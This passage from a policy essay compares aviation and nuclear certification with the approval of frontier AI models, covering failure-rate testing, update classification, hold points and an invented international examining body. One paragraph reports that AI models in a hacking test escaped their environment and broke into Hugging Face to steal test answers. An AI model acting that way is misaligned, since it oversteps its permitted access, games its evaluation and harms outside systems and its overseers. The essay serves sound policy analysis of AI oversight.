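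However, very low limits require impractically large samples. Levy and Perl calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality. After testing n sampled inputs, we can be 99% confident that the true failure rate is no more than √(2.3/n) above the measured one. A margin of 1 in 1,000 takes 2.3 million inputs. A margin of 1 in a billion, the aviation limit they use as an example, would take more than two billion billion. A simpler calculation, for a test with no failures, still needs about 4.6 billion trials. A developer could perhaps run that many short automated tests, but the grader would also have to be wrong less than once in a billion times.

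Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic braking camera. They divide the permitted risk among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, much as the British authority divided it among Concorde's possible failures. They acknowledge that this is only a proof of concept, and they did not certify a real camera.

Language models are even harder to assess. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the scores often didn't follow a bell curve, which removes the formal guarantee, although in one check the estimates came within 0.2 percentage points of the exact answer. Random sampling can also miss a narrow but catastrophic flaw. Most importantly for frontier AI, the method doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Someone looking for a jailbreak searches for the rare input that works and can then reuse it, so a low average failure rate offers little protection. Levy and Perl consider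 general-purpose models an open problem.

Existing AI tests provide weaker evidence than the numbers used in either industry. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) found that evaluations often fail to predict how models perform in real use, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website. Government testing institutes still have no common pass mark. For now, a numerical limit could work for a narrow question, such as how often a model's safeguards fail in a given language, but not for the safety of the whole model.

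### What would count as a minor change

An approved aircraft design stays the same until someone applies to change it. AI developers may keep changing a model after release by training it further (fine-tuning), adjusting its filters or connecting it to new tools. Aviation regulators treat a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on safety. That test could work for AI if regulators judge a change by what the model can do afterwards rather than by how much of the software changed.

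| Change | Likely class | What the examiner would check |
|---|---|---|
| Faster servers or a new screen layout | Minor | The developer's records, during an inspection |
| A filter that blocks a newly found jailbreak | Minor | A sample of earlier tests, while the model stays in use |
| More training in ordinary conversation | Minor, unless test results move noticeably | A sample of earlier tests, before release |
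| More training in biology or hacking | Major | All tests on that subject and a sample of the rest |
| Permission to run code or control laboratory equipment | Major, even if the model itself is unchanged | The model and its tools together |
| Publication of the weights | Major, and impossible to reverse | What users could do after removing the safeguards |

Under *Certified Safe*, a developer that fine-tuned a model during certification would have to repeat a large, representative sample of the tests already done. After release, the developer would notify the regulator of a safety fix and could usually keep the model in service during retesting. The regulator could keep its choice of tests secret so the developer couldn't prepare for them.

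Small changes can add up, as they did on the 737 MAX, so an examiner should compare each update with the last fully examined version, not just with the previous update. A model can also become more capable without any action by its developer, when outsiders build better software around it. *Certified Safe* deals with this by requiring periodic retests.

Shared approval is also more complicated when a company modifies another company's model. The FAA warns that a company modifying an aircraft may have to produce its own safety assessment for the affected parts if the original manufacturer won't share its data. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to a business that fine-tunes a downloaded model, but criminals who fine-tune one would not apply for approval.

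### Reviews that take years

The American review of the AP1000 reactor took nearly four years. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and released Fable 5 in June. With releases this close together, a review that began only when the developer submitted a finished model might not approve it until after its replacement was out.

Some of the work can start earlier, as test planning does in *Certified Safe*. The developer can also submit each result as soon as it is ready. The regulator can approve data centres in advance for models up to a certain level, based on how capable an attacker each centre could withstand. Incident reporting and staff vetting probably change slowly enough for the regulator to approve them in advance too. Each new model would then need tests of its abilities and safeguards, but not a new review of the whole company.

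AI tests can also be faster than flight tests, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Trials with people are slower. A study of whether a model helps beginners with difficult laboratory work may take weeks, however many computers the developer has. Regulators under deadline pressure might drop these trials first, although they provide some of the most informative evidence about biological weapons.

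### Why refusal protects less than it does in aviation

A country can keep an aircraft it has rejected off its runways, but rejecting an AI model is harder to enforce. The country can order the developer to block local customers, though some will disguise their location. If the weights are public, people can download and run the model without dealing with the developer.

The more serious objection is that the danger may come from abroad. Refusing to approve a model can keep a country's hospitals, courts and power companies from depending on a faulty system, but it can't stop a criminal in another country from using the model to break into those hospitals' computers, or a terrorist from using it to help make a biological weapon. Refusal works fairly well against unreliable or biased decisions but poorly against deliberate misuse or loss of control.

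A country with a small market may also gain little bargaining power by refusing to approve a model. If the developer withdrew from that market, the country would be no safer from attacks launched from other countries.

### Danger before release

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI later informed the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. A certificate required only for public release would not have prevented the intrusion.

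Nuclear hold points, such as the one before fuel loading, fit this problem better than an aircraft's type certificate. In the AI equivalent, a company would need permission before starting a large training run, continuing it past agreed points, connecting the model to tools, or using it internally.

*Certified Safe* shows how the training stage could work. The developer predicts, with a range of uncertainty, how well the model will perform at several points during training, and sets security to match. If the model does much better than predicted, the developer must tighten security, and the regulator may stop the run. Enforcing limits on internal use is harder, because a company could break them without customers noticing.

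Amodei has instead proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days between training a frontier model and using it for internal AI research, according to Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Anthropic has committed to 14 days, and only for research meant to improve future models' capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this far too short.

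Gould and Bostock used a forecasting model to estimate how much different waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These results depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how quickly AI can speed up its own development.

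A waiting period also ends on a fixed date, whatever the tests show, whereas at a hold point the developer must wait until the regulator is satisfied. Waiting periods are easier to write into a voluntary promise, but they protect people only if someone uses the time to look for problems and has the power to extend the period.

### What a second review adds

When one authority relies on another, the value of a second check depends on whether the second examiner makes the same mistakes. Suppose the first examiner misses a dangerous flaw with probability p. Let c be the probability that the second examiner also misses a flaw the first missed. The flaw then passes both reviews with probability p × c.

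Suppose 1,000 models each have one dangerous flaw, and the first examiner misses 10% of the flaws (p = 0.1). The values of c below are invented.

| Second review | c | Flaws that pass both | Extra flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Same tests and the same briefing from the developer | 0.95 | 95 | 5 |
| Same tests, with a different team and graders | 0.8 | 80 | 20 |
| Different tests with different access to the model | 0.3 | 30 | 70 |
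| Equally good and fully independent review | 0.1 | 10 | 90 |

Repeating the same tests catches five more flaws, while using different ones catches 70. The two reviews might cost the same.

Two examiners who each miss 10% of flaws will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent. The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and requires separate studies to check it. Engineers look for fires or burst tyres that could disable two systems at once, equipment installed too close together, and shared mistakes in design or maintenance. Two AI institutes could make the same mistake because they used the same benchmark or grading software, or because the developer hid the same information from both.

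Having more countries repeat the tests doesn't solve this. If the standard tests can't reveal 90 of the 100 flaws the first examiner missed, nineteen more countries running those tests could find at most the other ten. They would also produce more false alarms. If twenty independent examiners each wrongly rejected 5% of safe models, a safe model would have a 64% chance of being rejected by at least one of them.

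A validating authority usually checks only part of a model, so it catches fewer flaws than the table suggests. If 40% of the remaining flaws are in the subjects it checks, and it misses 30% of those, then c, the share of remaining flaws it misses, is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.72. It would catch 28 of the 100 flaws that the first examiner missed.

Nobody knows the values of p and c for frontier models. Authorities could estimate them by planting known flaws in a model and comparing which ones each team found. These estimates would probably be too optimistic, because people could plant only the kinds of flaws they had thought of.

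### An invented example

In this invented example, twelve countries create an AI developer by treaty and put its data centre in one of them, the host. With eight other countries, they also set up an international examining body. All twenty governments pay for this body, so its budget does not depend on the developer or on the twelve founding countries alone.

The host country's regulator controls the site under national law, as the French regulator does at ITER. Each of the twenty countries can accept the body's approval, validate it or refuse the model. The deadlines below run from the day training ends.

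| Deadline | Decision | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days before | Allow training to start | Host regulator, advised by the body | Predicted abilities, security and test plans |
| 40 days before | Pause training for six days | Host regulator | Hacking scores above the predicted range |
| Day 10 | Allow internal use | Host regulator, if the body agrees | Early tests for hacking, sabotage and escape from the test environment |
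| Day 45 | Approve the model | International body | Full examination |
| Day 45 | Acceptance in Country A | No new decision, because A's law recognises the body's approval | The body's approval |
| Day 60 | Authorise with a condition | Country B's regulator | The body's report and B's tests on two subjects |
| Day 75 | Refuse | Country C's regulator | The body's report |
| Day 150 | Class an update as major | International body | Description of the update and a quick set of tests |
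| Day 175 | Approve the update | International body | Repeated tests with the new tools attached |
| Day 201 | Suspend the model after an incident | International body, enforced by the host; B may act sooner | Reports from the victim and the developer |
| Day 212 | Let the model return | International body, then B | Tests of the correction |

**Release.** Country A has no AI testing institute, so it relies entirely on the body. Country B wants to check two subjects itself: safeguards in its main language, and attacks on software that controls its power stations. B's regulator receives the test plan before training ends and access to the model on day 10, so it needs only 15 more days after the body's report.

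B finds no problem with the power stations. But the model answers 40 out of 1,000 harmful requests in B's language, compared with 2 in the body's English tests. B therefore authorises the model on condition that the developer adds another filter for that language. B sends its results to the other countries, and two that had accepted the model adopt the same condition.

Country C accepts the body's measurements but not its conclusion. In a trial, the body found that the model might raise beginners' success at a dangerous laboratory task by up to 8 percentage points, allowing for uncertainty. The body's limit is 10 points, but C's is 5. C publishes this reason and offers to reconsider if a larger trial brings the upper estimate below 5.

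**The update.** On day 145 the developer asks to connect the model to laboratory equipment. It calls the change minor because it has barely altered the model itself. The body has five days to check the classification and decides that the change is major. It repeats the biology tests with the equipment attached, along with a secret sample of the other tests, and compares the results with those from the version it examined in full.

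The body approves the update on day 175, but only for registered laboratories. A's acceptance covers this decision too. B spends another week checking that its language filter still works with the new tools. The previous version stays available in A and B throughout, and C's refusal stands.

On day 200, someone in A uses a new jailbreak to break into a hospital's computers in C. C's refusal of the model didn't protect the hospital. The hospital notices the attack before the developer does, as happened with Hugging Face. C's regulator reports it to the body, which must accept warnings from any member, including one that has refused the model.

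B suspends the model within hours on its own authority. By day 201 the body orders a worldwide suspension, which the host can enforce at the data centre, and A's acceptance lapses automatically. The body has three days to publish its technical reasons. It then tests the developer's correction and investigates why its own examination missed the jailbreak. The model returns to service in A on day 212 and in B two days later.

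The host is the weak point because it controls the building and the computers, so it could cut off other members even if the treaty forbade it to do so without the body's agreement. Suspending the model also wouldn't stop someone who had already stolen the weights, so the decision on security made before training began may matter more than the decision to suspend.

Suppose a full examination takes 400 person-weeks and repeating the tests for the update takes 150. Suppose also that 13 of the twenty countries accept the model, six validate it and one refuses. The last column shows the testing effort if all twenty countries worked separately.

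| Work | Shared system, person-weeks | Separate reviews, person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Full examination | 400 | 8,000 |
| Reading the report in 13 accepting countries | 13 | None |
| Validation in six countries | 120 | None |
| C's review of the report | 10 | None |
| Coordination | 50 | None |
| All work on the update | 235 | 3,000 |
| Total | 828 | 11,000 |

The shared system takes about 8% of the effort that countries would need if they worked separately. This comparison is a little unfair, because those countries would copy one another's methods. Even if copying halved their work, they would still need more than six times as much effort as the shared system.

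Part of the time saved could go to another full examination by a rival team with different tests, bringing the total to 1,228 person-weeks. Based on the earlier figures, 30 of every 1,000 dangerous flaws would then go undetected, compared with at least 90 after twenty reviews that used the same tests. Twenty separate reviews with different tests could miss even fewer, but there probably aren't enough experts to do them.

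The 13 accepting countries save the most effort but have the least protection against the body's mistakes. Any flaw the body misses reaches all of them on the same day.

### The case for purely national approval

The government that has to deal with the damage from an AI model should decide whether to allow the model, and voters can punish that government if it chooses badly. National regulators can also act under their own laws without waiting for a treaty. If they work separately, one regulator's mistake need not affect the others, and a country with stricter standards doesn't have to compromise with its neighbours. Fewer people also have access to secrets about the most advanced models. In June 2026 Amodei proposed a national system of this kind.

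This case is strongest for a country with its own frontier developers and testing institute, and most countries have neither. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with institutes that test frontier models. The others could pass laws requiring approval but would depend on foreign evidence to apply them. Many would probably copy the same few tests and so lose much of the benefit of separate reviews.

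National approval also doesn't deal with attacks from abroad, such as the one on the hospital in C. Similarly, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States probably can't make the risk from AI very small on its own, because that would take many years of slower progress and the American lead over China is much shorter. People who expect safety research to succeed sooner will find this less persuasive, but they still need a way to deal with a dangerous model developed in a country with weaker rules.

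### The case for purely international approval

If a model can cause harm in any country, the country with the weakest regulator helps determine everyone's safety. A single international authority would stop developers from choosing the most lenient country. It could hire the best examiners, test each model once and withdraw a model everywhere at the same time. It could also solve a problem that companies say they can't solve themselves. Experts told Fortune that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it, and that AI companies want neutral rules that bind everyone at once. Competing governments have much the same problem.

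However, a single authority's mistakes would apply in every country. If it missed a flaw, no country would have the right to re-examine the model, and if its members came under political pressure, no regulator could reach a different decision. B's language problem might have gone unnoticed. C's disagreement would be harder to settle, because no test can determine whether a society should tolerate an extra risk of 5 or 10 percentage points.

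The authority would also depend on national governments to enforce its decisions. It could order a data centre to shut down, but the host country's police and courts would have to carry out the order. Unlike EASA, it would have no established legal system to support it.

The case for a binding international decision is stronger when the question is whether a developer may start a dangerous training run or publish a model's weights than when it is whether a hospital or school may use the model. A country can still prevent that use by refusing the model, but refusing it later wouldn't protect the country from the training run or the published weights.
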